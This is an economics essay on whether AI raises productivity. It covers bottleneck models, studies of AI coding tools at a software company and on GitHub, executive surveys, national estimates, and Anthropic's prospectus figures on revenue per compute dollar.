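Automated laboratories can remove some delays but not others. A laboratory that runs 1,000 experiments at once instead of 10 can screen possible battery materials 100 times as fast. But if each experiment takes two weeks and depends on the result of the previous one, 20 of them still take 40 weeks.

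New products may also need a different mix of thought and physical work. If people spend more on computer games and AI tutoring and less on cars, the physical sector's weight falls. At an elasticity of 0.5, reducing that weight from 50 to 10 percent would raise the ceiling on output from 2 to 10.

In medicine, a more effective product can need less testing. Amodei argues that clinical trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need many patients to detect any benefit. Suppose half of patients recover without a drug. By the standard formula, a trial needs about 1,560 patients in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drug that raises recovery to 55 percent. If the drug raises recovery to 80 percent, the trial needs fewer than 40 per group. Better drug design therefore reduces the need for a physical input, patients. Regulators approved the first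 mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 in nine months, and Amodei thinks two months would have been enough.

Safety testing is harder to speed up this way. However well a drug works, a trial must treat about 30,000 people to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects one patient in 10,000.

### How large is the elasticity of substitution?

According to Kording and Marinescu, nobody has directly measured how easily intelligence can replace physical inputs. They take the value of 0.6 from a 2021 study of capital and labour in American manufacturing, reasoning that capital resembles the physical input and labour resembles intelligence. The comparison is loose, since factory workers also do physical work. If firms can replace manual work with machines more easily than they can replace machines with intelligence, the right value is lower than 0.6.

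For research, Jones relies on a 2019 study he wrote with Mohammad Ahmadpoor. They estimated θ separately for hundreds of scientific and technical fields and found it below zero in all of them. The median was about −1, which again means an elasticity of substitution of about 0.5. This study is more relevant here than the manufacturing figure because it concerns research. However, it compares projects with different people, and a weak AI model may hold a project back more or less than a weak colleague does.

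Jones also argues from experience with earlier tools. His computer takes a minute to solve a large regression that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics hasn't advanced millions of times faster. Telescopes and microscopes improved on human sight by similarly large amounts. Kording and Marinescu add that computers and communications technology never contributed more than one percentage point to annual economic growth, even at their peak in the 1990s and 2000s.

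These cases are weaker evidence than they look, because a huge improvement in a minor task has a small effect even when tasks can more easily substitute for each other. Suppose regression makes up 2 percent of the work in economics by weight. With an elasticity of substitution of 1, which puts no ceiling on the overall speedup, a millionfold improvement in regression would speed up economics by only 32 percent. The history of computing therefore fits either strong bottlenecks or a small role for the tasks that computers took over.

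If the elasticity is below 1, output has a ceiling, but how high it is depends heavily on the exact value. With equal weights, output can rise to at most 2 times its starting level at an elasticity of 0.5, 2.8 times at 0.6, and 512 times at 0.9. Kording and Marinescu simulated elasticities from 0.5 to about 0.9, which covers roughly this whole range of ceilings.

Jones suggests measuring θ by experiment. Researchers would list the tasks in a real project, vary how much human or AI work goes into each, and see how the result changes. His example is PaperBench, a test in which AI agents try to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers, divided into 8,316 separately graded tasks. But PaperBench covers research done almost entirely on computers, so learning how strongly physical work holds back AI would require building a comparable test for a chemistry or biology laboratory.

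## Why are the gains smaller in firms and national statistics?

Software is a good place to measure how much of a gain on one task reaches the finished product, because programmers' tools record nearly every step of their work. A programmer writes lines of code, saves related changes together as a commit, and bundles commits into a pull request, which is a request for colleagues to check the changes and merge them into the product. The merged code is later packaged as a release that people can install. AI can make writing code far faster while hardly speeding up releases.

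### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many.

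AI may not have caused the whole rise, since other things at the company changed too. He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change over the same months among developers whose AI use stayed the same. If one developer goes from 20 to 30 pull requests while the others go from 20 to 24, the estimated gain from AI is 25 percent (30/24). Their main estimate is that AI had multiplied output by 1.46 by April 2026. Output rose about 12 percent as soon as developers started using AI, and the rest of the gain came as they used it more.

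The size of the effect is uncertain. Two methods that compare users only with people who hadn't yet started using AI put the average effect over the whole period at 14 and 18 percent, and neither figure is significant at the 5 percent level. High output may also partly cause heavy use, because developers who write more code have more occasions to use AI.

The extra pull requests cost more than the average one. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on Claude Code, the company's main AI tool, rose from $42 to $856 per developer, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold, an elasticity of about 0.18. In April the tool cost about $19 per pull request. But the 18 or so additional pull requests per developer came with $814 in additional spending, or about $45 each, even if AI caused the whole increase. These figures leave out Cursor, an older tool the company dropped in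 February 2026. At $120 an hour, $45 pays for less than half an hour of an engineer's time, so the additional spending may still have been worthwhile if the extra pull requests were useful.

The pull requests also had to be reviewed. The company's pull requests tripled in number while its human reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. The company coped mainly by handing reviews to AI. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share that received a written comment from a person fell from 39 to 21 percent. Pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20 percent longer to go from first human review to merging than other pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month.

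He and colleagues found no sudden loss of quality. Developers didn't undo a larger share of their changes, and pull requests got bigger, so people weren't just splitting the same work into smaller pieces. But these checks could miss defects that take longer to appear. Pull requests that fixed bugs grew faster than those that added features, and the data can't show whether the bugs were old or came from the new AI-written code, in which case some of the extra output only repaired other extra output.

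At one company, AI helped much less with old code. Adopting it raised output by 44 percent in projects created since 2022, but by only 12 percent in older ones, an increase that could be due to chance. The result for older projects is closer to what METR found among programmers working on mature projects. The researchers regard their results as an upper bound for the industry, because the company put no limit on AI spending and had many new projects.

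### From lines of code to finished software

A pull request is still an intermediate product. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) follows the work through to releases, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest website for sharing code. It matches each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who was similarly active exactly a year earlier, when undetected AI use was less likely. The table shows how much adopters' output had risen 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, relative to the change in the comparison group. Autocomplete suggests code as a person types, while a supervised agent writes and edits files as the developer watches.

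| Stage of work | Effect of autocomplete | Effect of supervised agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% |

Autonomous agents, which take on a whole task and report back, increased commits further. With all the tools together, commits rose 180 percent, projects 50 percent and releases 30 percent.

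Nobody assigned the tools at random, so people may have adopted them at the start of a busy period. To check for this, Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to two products without AI. Subscribers to GitHub's paid plan were briefly more active and then returned to normal. Adopters of Docker, a tool for packaging software, still made 23 percent more commits months later. The estimates for AI tools could be biased by a similar amount, but that is far smaller than the 109 percent increase for supervised agents.

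To explain why the gain shrinks, Demirer and colleagues use the same kind of production function as Kording and Marinescu. Each stage combines the output of the stage before with people's work, such as reviewing and testing. If the earlier stage's output is multiplied by G and people's work stays the same, this stage's output is multiplied by

[θ · G^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), with ρ = 1 − 1/σ.

Here θ is the pre-AI elasticity of this stage's output with respect to the earlier stage's output, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between the earlier stage's output and people's work. The autocomplete results fit best with θ at 0.75 and σ at 0.25. This σ is even lower than the 0.5 that Jones uses for research.

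With those values, 228 percent more code leads to about 54 percent more files, 30 percent more commits, 19 percent more pull requests, 13 percent more projects and 9.1 percent more releases. If a tool wrote an unlimited amount of code but helped with nothing else, releases would rise by 9.5 percent, so the marginal return on writing code even faster is almost zero. The formula is a rough guide because it uses the same two constants for all five stages, an assumption made by Demirer and colleagues.

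Supervised agents raised releases by more than autocomplete did because they also help with later stages, such as preparing pull requests. So the newer tools had a larger return in finished software, but the return varied by product. Adopters of Claude Code made 29 percent more releases, while the estimate for adopters of OpenAI's Codex was close to zero. The people who adopted autocomplete in 2022 were also more active programmers than those who adopted agents in 2025, so the two columns compare different groups.

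Both studies found that the benefit grew over the months. He and colleagues emphasise accumulated use, while Demirer and colleagues attribute the growth mainly to better models, because the model behind autocomplete barely changed during their study and its users did not improve in the same way. The company's data can't show which explanation is right. He and colleagues looked for jumps in output after three Claude model launches, but found an equally large jump in August 2025, before any of the three. An employer deciding whether to spend on training or on newer models would need to know which explanation is right.

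Across all programmers, the effect looks smaller still. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) trained a program to recognise AI-written functions in code by 160,000 developers. They estimated that AI writes 29 percent of new Python functions in the United States but has raised online code contributions by only 3.6 percent. When AI writes a function that a programmer would have written anyway, AI's share of the code rises without any increase in the total.

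Demirer advises companies to move effort to wherever work piles up. In *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Eastwood reports that Demirer suggests smaller teams, retraining some programmers to merge and release software, and using AI to cut the paperwork around approvals. Under the formula, releases could also double if people's work at the later stages doubled along with the code.

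### More apps, but no more use

A release has value only if somebody uses it. Demirer and colleagues counted new products in four software stores and measured how much people used them in their first three months. New iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month before mid-2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. New Chrome browser extensions rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000. New apps on Google's Android store partly recovered after a long decline, while SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, had no increase.

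Total use of the new products did not rise in any of the stores. New iPhone apps collected about as many ratings in 2025 as in 2024, and new Android apps got about as many downloads. Downloads of new Chrome extensions continued to fall. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79 to 86 percent.

A rising share of failures doesn't prove Demirer and colleagues' conclusion that the additional apps have brought consumers little benefit. If new apps had doubled from 40,000 to 80,000 a month while the failure share rose from 79 to 86 percent, the number that found an audience would still have grown from 8,400 to 11,200. Flat totals are evidence against a wave of popular new products, but some people might have found an app that suits them better without spending more time on their phones.

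The new apps may get little use because they are poor, in which case a model that can also test and refine them should help. Or they may be good but people have no time to discover them, and then a better model will mainly produce more apps that nobody tries. Demirer and colleagues can't tell which explanation is right. Their figures also leave out software that companies write for their own use, which already has users.

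### What executives report

To measure the effect on firms in general, *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. It asked how AI had affected employment and productivity, measured as sales per employee, over the previous three years. Executives chose from five answers, ranging from a fall of more than 5 percent to a rise of more than 5 percent. Eighty-nine percent reported no effect on productivity, and more than 90 percent reported none on employment.

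The researchers averaged the answers by counting a small effect as 2.5 percent and a large one as 7.5 percent, which gave a productivity gain of 0.29 percent over three years. This method is crude because it treats a firm whose productivity doubled the same as one that gained 6 percent. But so many firms reported no effect that the average would still be small unless a few had gained enormously.

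AI may save staff time without changing sales per employee, the measure in this survey. Fisher (2025), in *Everybody's using AI. So why isn't productivity budging?*, describes a survey in which AI saved employees 2.8 percent of their time, or about 13 minutes in an eight-hour day. In a company of 100 people, that equals nearly three full-time jobs. But if nobody leaves and the company sells no more, its sales per employee stay the same. An executive would then be right to report no effect on that measure, even if staff were answering customers more carefully or going home less tired.

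The executives expected much larger gains over the next three years. On average, they predicted that AI would raise productivity by 1.4 percent and cut employment by 0.7 percent. American executives expected a productivity gain of about 2.3 percent. In the UK, the expected gain had risen from 1.5 to 1.9 percent in less than a year. Executives in these surveys have predicted their own sales a year ahead fairly accurately, but they are much more familiar with sales than with the effects of AI. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), a separate survey of American executives, found little sign that AI would soon reduce total employment. Larger companies expected cuts, but smaller ones expected modest employment gains.

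People also report gains in their own productivity more often than gains in their company's profits. In *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, eight in ten respondents said AI had made them personally more productive, but only 37 percent said it had contributed anything to their company's profits before interest and taxes. The latter figure was 39 percent in the previous year's survey (Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues, 2025). Over the same year, the share of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue that were scaling AI agents rose from 27 to 40 percent.

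The share can stay flat even if the additional agents raised profits, because a company counts once whether AI adds a little to its profit or ten times as much. "Scaling" can also mean using agents in only a small part of the business. *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* (IDM, 2026) reports that in a McKinsey survey with 1,719 responses from May and June 2026, 12 percent of respondents said their organisations were scaling agents in IT, compared with 3 percent in manufacturing. To measure the marginal return, McKinsey would have to ask the same companies each year how much they spent on AI and how much profit it brought them.

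### How many firms use AI

Adoption figures are even harder to compare. Yotzov and colleagues found that 69 percent of all firms and 78 percent of American firms used AI, but the US Census Bureau's survey of businesses put the American share at 18 percent in December 2025. Yotzov and colleagues showed executives a list of technologies that included image processing and robots, so they may have counted firms that would have answered no to a general question about AI.

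The Census Bureau's figures for the share of firms using AI, 5 percent in February 2024 and 18 percent in December 2025, are not directly comparable because the survey question changed in between. The old question covered using AI to produce goods or services, and the new one covers using it in any business function. A firm that uses a chatbot only to draft job advertisements could have answered no to the first and yes to the second. On the new question alone, the share rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months, as the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026).

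Low adoption can explain a small national effect even if AI works well where firms use it. If firms that produce a fifth of national output each gain 5 percent, the country gains 1 percent. But low adoption alone can't explain the executives' answers, because most of their firms already used AI, although many used it lightly. The executives spent an average of 1.5 hours a week on it, and 28 percent didn't use it at all.

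### From tasks to the whole economy

Economists can also estimate the national gain from experiments on individual tasks. The usual method multiplies three numbers:

national productivity gain = share of work exposed to AI × productivity gain on that work × labour's share of costs.

The calculation includes labour's share because AI is assumed to speed up people's work without changing the cost of buildings and machines. Merali multiplies the share of work (0.199) by the gain (1.751) and labour's share (0.57) to get about 20 percent over ten years. The economist Daron Acemoglu used the same method in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) and got at most 0.66 percent.

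Nearly all of this thirtyfold difference comes from the middle number. Acemoglu assumed that AI would save 27 percent of labour costs on the tasks it performs, and that companies would find it worthwhile for only 23 percent of the exposed tasks within ten years. That averages 6.2 percent across all exposed work, compared with Merali's 175 percent. Merali's gain per task is 6.5 times as large, and he applied it to more than four times as many tasks. Acemoglu based his figure on experiments with early chatbots and kept AI's abilities fixed, while Merali started from the gain in his own experiment and assumed it would grow as models improve.

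Multiplying the three numbers works well for small gains but overstates large ones. It is exact for gains of any size only if extra output from the work that AI speeds up can perfectly replace everything else the economy needs. The table compares multiplication with Kording and Marinescu's formula at two elasticities of substitution (σ). It assumes that the exposed work makes up 11.3 percent of all costs (0.199 × 0.57) and that other inputs stay fixed.

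| Gain on exposed work | Simple multiplication | σ = 1 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.2% (Acemoglu's assumptions) | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 11% (tasks take 10% less time) | 1.3% | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| 81% (earnings per minute in Merali's experiment) | 9.2% | 7.0% | 5.4% |
| 175% (Merali's ten-year projection) | 19.9% | 12.2% | 7.8% |

At σ = 0.5, even infinitely productive AI would add only about 13 percent if it helped with only the same fifth of tasks. The low estimate hardly changes across the columns, because bottlenecks matter little when the gain is small.

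The estimated national gain depends even more on the starting point than on σ. Using the time saved in Merali's experiment instead of the rise in earnings per minute lowers the gain to about 1 percent before any further progress in AI.

Extending the trend for ten years adds uncertainty. Task time fell by about 8 percent per year of model progress, but the data are compatible with anything from less than 1 percent to about 16 percent. Compounded over a decade and put into the simple formula with no starting gain, the low end of that range gives a national gain of under 1 percent and the high end gives about 50 percent. The 8 percent estimate may also include some of the one-time gain from having any AI at all.

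Both calculations could also be too low. They keep the exposed share of work at about a fifth, although better models should help with more kinds of work. If that share doubled, so would the gain under the simple formula. They also leave out new products and faster research, which could matter more over ten years than doing today's tasks more quickly.

Other estimates fall between Acemoglu's and Merali's. According to Yotzov and colleagues, Misch and colleagues used Acemoglu's framework for Europe and estimated a gain of 1.1 percent over five years, while Briggs and Kodnani expected generative AI to add 1.5 percentage points a year to American labour productivity growth for a decade. Acemoglu's total comes to less than 0.07 points a year, and Merali's to about 1.8, which would double the long-run growth rate that Jones uses for the United States.

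National statistics can't yet distinguish between most of these views. The executives' estimate of 0.29 percent over three years is about 0.1 percentage points a year. Productivity growth often changes by more than a point from one quarter to the next, for example when companies lay off staff at the start of a recession, so an effect of 0.1 points would be too small to detect. Even a strong year wouldn't prove that AI was responsible. Economists would want to see larger gains in the industries that use AI most, after accounting for productive firms being more likely to adopt it.

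### Delay or a low return?

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that computers were everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Companies had bought computers long before they reorganised work and trained staff to use them well. A study by He and colleagues describes the same pattern in their software company, where output approached the target only ten months after the announcement and after the company had rebuilt its review process around AI.

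Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson gave a more precise version of this argument in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). Suppose 100 employees produce $10 million of software a year, and their company assigns five of them to redesign how it tests code. Output falls to $9.5 million, so measured productivity falls by 5 percent. But the five have built a lasting process, and if statisticians counted it as a $500,000 investment, productivity would be unchanged. The next year all 100 return to their usual work, and the new process raises output to $11 million. Measured productivity rises by 16 percent, although the real improvement is 10 percent. On a chart, measured productivity dips and then climbs, like the letter J.

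Unmeasured investment has to keep growing to hide a continuing gain, because a constant amount lowers measured output by the same percentage every year and doesn't change its growth rate. To hide one percentage point of growth a year for three years, unmeasured investment would have to rise to 3 percent of national output by the third year, or $900 billion a year in a $30 trillion economy. Some hidden investment is plausible. American employees told Yotzov and colleagues that they used AI for about 1.8 hours a week. If they spent a quarter of that time learning and experimenting, it would take up about 1 percent of a 40-hour week, which is enough to hide a modest gain but not a large one.

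The J-curve also can't explain the software store results, since Demirer and colleagues counted ratings and downloads directly. A simpler delay might explain them, if people take longer than three months to discover new apps. In their data, commits settled at a higher level within about five weeks after programmers adopted agents, but releases rose gradually, so some of the gain had probably not yet reached users.

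If the gains are small because they are delayed, firms that keep using the same model should gain more each year, and those that reorganise should gain more than those that only buy subscriptions. If the return is low, a firm's results should level off once its staff know the tool, whatever else the firm changes. The software company's output kept rising, but its models improved at the same time, so the rise doesn't show which explanation is right. A cleaner test would keep some teams on an older model while others upgraded, and independently vary which teams received training and extra reviewers.

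The executives' forecasts provide a slower test of whether the gains from AI are only delayed. Yotzov and colleagues plan to repeat their surveys twice a year. If the gains are only delayed, the reported three-year gain should rise from 0.29 percent towards the predicted 1.4 percent by the end of 2028. Better models could also cause a rise, so it wouldn't prove that slow reorganisation had held the gains back. If the figure stays near 0.3 percent while models keep improving and firms have had three more years to adapt, delay will be a much less convincing explanation.

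## Are AI developers earning back what they spend?

A company that subscribes to an AI model pays for it immediately, even if its productivity takes years to rise. The developers who sell the models can therefore show a return long before their customers can. Developers' accounts show how their spending turns into revenue, rather than into productivity for their customers. The most detailed accounts so far are in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its first public share sale, which it filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission in October 2026.

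### What Anthropic earned and lost

Anthropic's revenue rose from $386 million in 2024 to $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. In the first half of 2026 it reached $16.29 billion, 14 times as much as in the first half of 2025. An amended filing in November reported third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, notes that the 2026 accounts are unaudited. Companies that sell shares to the American public must have their annual accounts audited, but not their part-year accounts.

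Anthropic has not yet earned back what it has spent. Its operating losses, which leave out the effects of financing, were $2.98 billion in 2024, $8.06 billion in 2025 and $1.26 billion in the first nine months of 2026, a total of $12.3 billion. But its losses per dollar of revenue fell from $7.72 in 2024 to $1.76 in 2025 and about 4 cents in those nine months of 2026.

The net loss for those nine months was far larger, at $104 billion. Of that, $94.3 billion reflects changes in the value of financing agreements, according to Anews' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026). Most of these agreements are notes that investors can exchange for shares. Suppose an investor lends a company $1 billion and may take shares instead of repayment. If those shares rise in value to $5 billion, the company has to record a $4 billion loss, although it has paid nothing. Anthropic's paper losses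 grew because investors valued the company more highly, so those losses don't show whether its chips earn back what they cost.

Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used over the nine months, according to the research firm Sacra. This figure looks better than the operating result partly because the company pays its staff largely in shares, which uses no cash.

### Revenue per dollar of compute

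Compute is Anthropic's largest expense. Its spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $2.33 billion in the first half of 2025 to $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, while average revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.50 to $1.82. Between the two periods, revenue grew by $15.13 billion and compute spending by $6.62 billion, so each extra dollar of compute came with about $2.29 of extra revenue, more than the average in either period. Revenue grew as if each 1% increase in compute spending raised it by about 2% (an elasticity of about 2).

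Quarterly figures show a steeper climb. Anthropic earned $0.40 of revenue per compute dollar in the first quarter of 2025 and $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. The ratio was still only about 0.69 at the end of 2025 (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*). The table combines these ratios with the reported totals. Some quarterly amounts are approximate because they were calculated by subtraction.

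| Quarter | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue per compute dollar | Extra revenue per extra compute dollar since the previous quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third, 2025 | $1.4 billion | $2.1 billion | $0.67 | |
| Fourth, 2025 | $2.0 billion | $3.0 billion | $0.69 | $0.70 |
| First, 2026 | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | $1.40 | $6 |
| Second, 2026 | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $2.08 | $3.15 |
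| Third, 2026 | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | $1.72 | $1.25 |

The last column rose from 70 cents to $6, then fell to $1.25, all within a year. The true return on another dollar of compute probably didn't change that much. The figures swing because revenue and compute grow at different times and for different reasons.

### Why this is not the return on an extra dollar

Anthropic links the rise in revenue per compute dollar to capacity that it bought 12 to 18 months ahead. When demand surged in early 2026, the company was mostly paying for chips it had ordered in 2025 based on a more modest forecast, so sales per chip rose sharply. That rise doesn't show what an additional chip would earn when demand is normal. Cause and effect also run in both directions, because Anthropic orders more compute when it expects more sales.

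Most of Anthropic's compute goes to work that brings in no revenue at the time. Tom's Hardware estimates that serving customers took at most 27 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026, while training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude took at least 66 percent. A model trained this year may earn most of its money next year. If research takes a year to pay off, we should compare revenue in early 2026 with serving costs in the same months ($2.38 billion) plus research compute from a year earlier ($1.20 billion). That gives $4.55 of revenue per compute dollar instead of $1.82.

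The same assumption can be used to test whether returns on research are falling. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic kept $10.8 billion, about 66 percent of its revenue, after paying for serving, marketing and fees to the partners that resell Claude. That is nine times what it spent on research compute a year earlier. Spending on research compute rose to $5.93 billion in the first half of 2026. For the return to stay the same, Anthropic would have to keep about $53 billion in the first half of 2027, which at the same margin means $80 billion of revenue. If revenue keeps growing at the third quarter's rate of 47 percent a quarter, it will reach about $90 billion in that half-year. At 30 percent a quarter, it would reach only $66 billion, and each dollar of research compute would have brought in less than before.

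Serving customers is a much cheaper way to get revenue in the short run. Serving costs rose by only $1.36 billion between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, so each extra dollar of serving came with about $11 of extra revenue. Anthropic also says that customers wanted more than its compute could supply, so it could probably have earned more that spring by moving chips from research to customers, though its next model would then have been later or weaker. But the $11 can't be the return on serving alone, because nobody would have bought the extra answers if earlier research had not made them worth buying.

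Customers who pay by use accounted for $24.2 billion of the $30.7 billion increase in Anthropic's revenue over nine months, and subscriptions accounted for the rest. According to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*, a group of customers who spent $100 on Claude a year earlier would now spend roughly $900, even after allowing for those who left. Better models probably encouraged this, but so did agents that use many more tokens per task.

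For the customer, spending on AI is an input. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, spending on Claude Code rose far faster than the number of merged pull requests. Measured by revenue, Anthropic's return from a customer like that would look huge, even while the customer's own marginal return was falling.

### A weaker third quarter

Anthropic's revenue grew 47 percent in the third quarter of 2026, after growing 144 percent in the second. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million. The loss included $2 billion in charges, unrelated to the return on AI, for matching employees' donations to charity. Without those charges, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

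Anthropic spent 58 percent of its revenue on compute, up from 48 percent. About half of the quarter's compute spending, $5 billion, went to short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than long-term ones. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) cites TechCrunch's view that the lower margin is more likely temporary than lasting, since Anthropic plans to replace this capacity with cheaper long-term contracts.

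The higher price of short-term capacity could explain the whole drop in revenue per compute dollar. If short-term capacity costs 50 percent more, the same chips would have cost $3.3 billion under long contracts instead of $5 billion, and revenue per compute dollar would have been $2.07. That is almost exactly the second quarter's figure, so if that quarter included little short-term capacity, each chip brought in about as much revenue as before and only its price changed.

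But a developer whose sales outrun its forecasts has to pay the higher price to serve the next customer. Part of Anthropic's high return in early 2026 came from ordering cheap capacity well in advance, which it can't repeat at short notice.

Slower sales may also reflect competition. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) attributes the slowdown to a period when Claude compared poorly with rival models in practical use. He says that people disliked Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, while OpenAI's Astra was impressive. He also mentions claims that customers use less AI in the third quarter anyway. This is one commentator's interpretation. He expected growth to pick up in the fourth quarter, but in October Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $71 billion to $81 billion, or 14 percent, about the same pace as in the third quarter.

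### Compute that Anthropic has promised to buy

Anthropic has agreed to buy far more compute than it has used so far. Tully counted seven contracts worth $630 billion. Muppidi and Hirsch's *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business* cites a New York Times tally of as much as $807 billion. The counts differ partly because some contracts state a minimum and others a maximum, and because some payments depend on how much capacity the supplier delivers. In its November amendment, Anthropic put the total at about $895.4 billion, including contracts signed after September. About $70 billion of that is due within 12 months.

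Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five deals with the largest stated amounts will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers have delivered the capacity. Anthropic would then need to earn about $178 billion a year to keep compute at 58 percent of revenue. That is 2.2 times its annualised revenue in October, but its revenue grew twelvefold in the past year, so it might get there quickly.

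If Anthropic's revenue levelled off at $81 billion a year, it would lose about $45 billion a year. Compute would cost $103 billion a year, and its other costs, excluding the donations, ran at about $23 billion a year in the third quarter. From early 2027, Anthropic can cancel its contract with SpaceXAI at 90 days' notice, which would cut annual costs by about $37 billion and reduce the loss to about $7 billion. Smaller deals, and others that begin later, would increase the loss again.

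By Tully's count, Anthropic can't cancel 70 percent of its chip contracts by value, while many of its customers can leave at any time. Five customers provide about a quarter of its revenue. The marginal return on these chips therefore depends on demand several years from now, and Anthropic has to pay for most of them even if that demand doesn't appear.

### What investors expect

Investors were willing to take that risk. Two days before trading began, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gave an expected price of $70 to $78 a share. Anthropic sold the shares at $83 and raised $81.3 billion. The shares were up more than 30 percent when trading opened, but Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut* gives a closing price of $97.17, 17 percent above the sale price.

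Anthropic was worth about $1.4 trillion at the sale price and about $1.6 trillion at the close, which was 20 times its annualised October revenue. If investors want 10 percent a year on the closing value, and get it from profits that no longer grow, Anthropic must eventually make $160 billion a year in profit, twice its annualised October revenue. The share price reflects what investors hope the next trillion dollars of compute will earn, and they may be wrong.

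Anthropic had free cash flow of $3.45 billion in the first half of 2026, meaning it brought in that much more cash than it spent, including on investment. Analysts at Goldman Sachs still don't expect it to have a full year of positive free cash flow until 2030. The forecast makes sense if most of the spending on capacity is still to come.

### Who pays for the chips

Anthropic could show positive cash flow partly because other companies had bought the chips it used. Its own capital spending in the first half of 2026 was $482 million, about a twentieth of its compute bill. Suppose a cloud company spends $10 billion on a data centre and rents it to a developer for $2.5 billion a year. In the first year the developer records a cost of $2.5 billion, although the industry has spent $10 billion. If the developer leaves after two years, it has paid $5 billion, and the cloud company has to find another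 tenant or lose the other $5 billion.

So an AI developer can be profitable while the industry as a whole is not, and other companies can end up bearing the risk. In one recent deal, banks and an investment firm will fund a company that buys chips from Broadcom and leases them to Anthropic. Dina reports that Broadcom has agreed to absorb losses on the $63 billion lease if Anthropic defaults. Broadcom would then lose part of what it earned from selling the chips.

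The same companies often play several roles in these deals. Amazon owns nearly 15 percent of Anthropic and Google about 13 percent, and both sell it compute, resell Claude and compete with it. If a cloud company invests $10 billion in a developer and the developer spends it on that company's chips, the cloud company records $10 billion of revenue although no outside customer has paid anything. Adding up the revenue of every company in the chain would count the same dollar when a customer pays the developer and again when the developer pays for compute. To judge whether the whole investment pays off, we would have to compare payments from customers outside the industry with the cost of the chips and buildings.

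Nobody can yet make that comparison from published accounts. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also build data centres for other customers and for their own products, so their total capital spending covers more than AI. OpenAI has filed confidentially for a share sale, but Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* reports that it has pushed its listing to next year. Until OpenAI publishes a prospectus, nobody can check whether its revenue per dollar of compute is similar to Anthropic's. The two figures might differ a good deal, because a developer with many free users uses compute to serve people who pay nothing.

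### Ten times the revenue for 15 ECI points

Revenue per compute dollar leaves out capability. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, linked capability to revenue in August 2026, when it observed that revenue rises about tenfold for every 15 points on the ECI. Anthropic's growth fits this well. The best models have gained about 14 to 16 points a year, and Anthropic's revenue grew ninefold in 2024, twelvefold in 2025 and twelvefold again in the year to the third quarter of 2026.

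Ten times the training compute also adds about 15 ECI points. If both relationships were causal, ten times the compute would bring ten times the revenue (an elasticity of 1), and each additional dollar spent would bring in as much revenue as the last. Sam Altman's claim that value grows faster than cost would be slightly too optimistic, but his conclusion that investment should continue would hold for any developer already earning more than it spends.

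The observation can't establish that much, because anything else that grew tenfold a year would fit it equally well. The number of customers spending at least $100,000 a year with Anthropic rose from about 950 to 11,900, also roughly twelvefold. Some of these customers would probably have signed up even if the models had stopped improving, because companies need time to try a new product and approve a budget.

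Suppose better models caused only half of the growth in revenue, measured on a logarithmic scale. Each 15-point gain would then multiply revenue by √10, or about 3.2, instead of 10. A developer that spends $10 billion and earns $20 billion could spend another $90 billion to gain 15 points. With a multiplier of 10, the extra spending would bring in another $180 billion. With a multiplier of 3.2, it would bring in only $43 billion, and the developer would lose money on it. The revenue trend is the same in both cases, so a developer can't tell from it whether the extra spending would be profitable.

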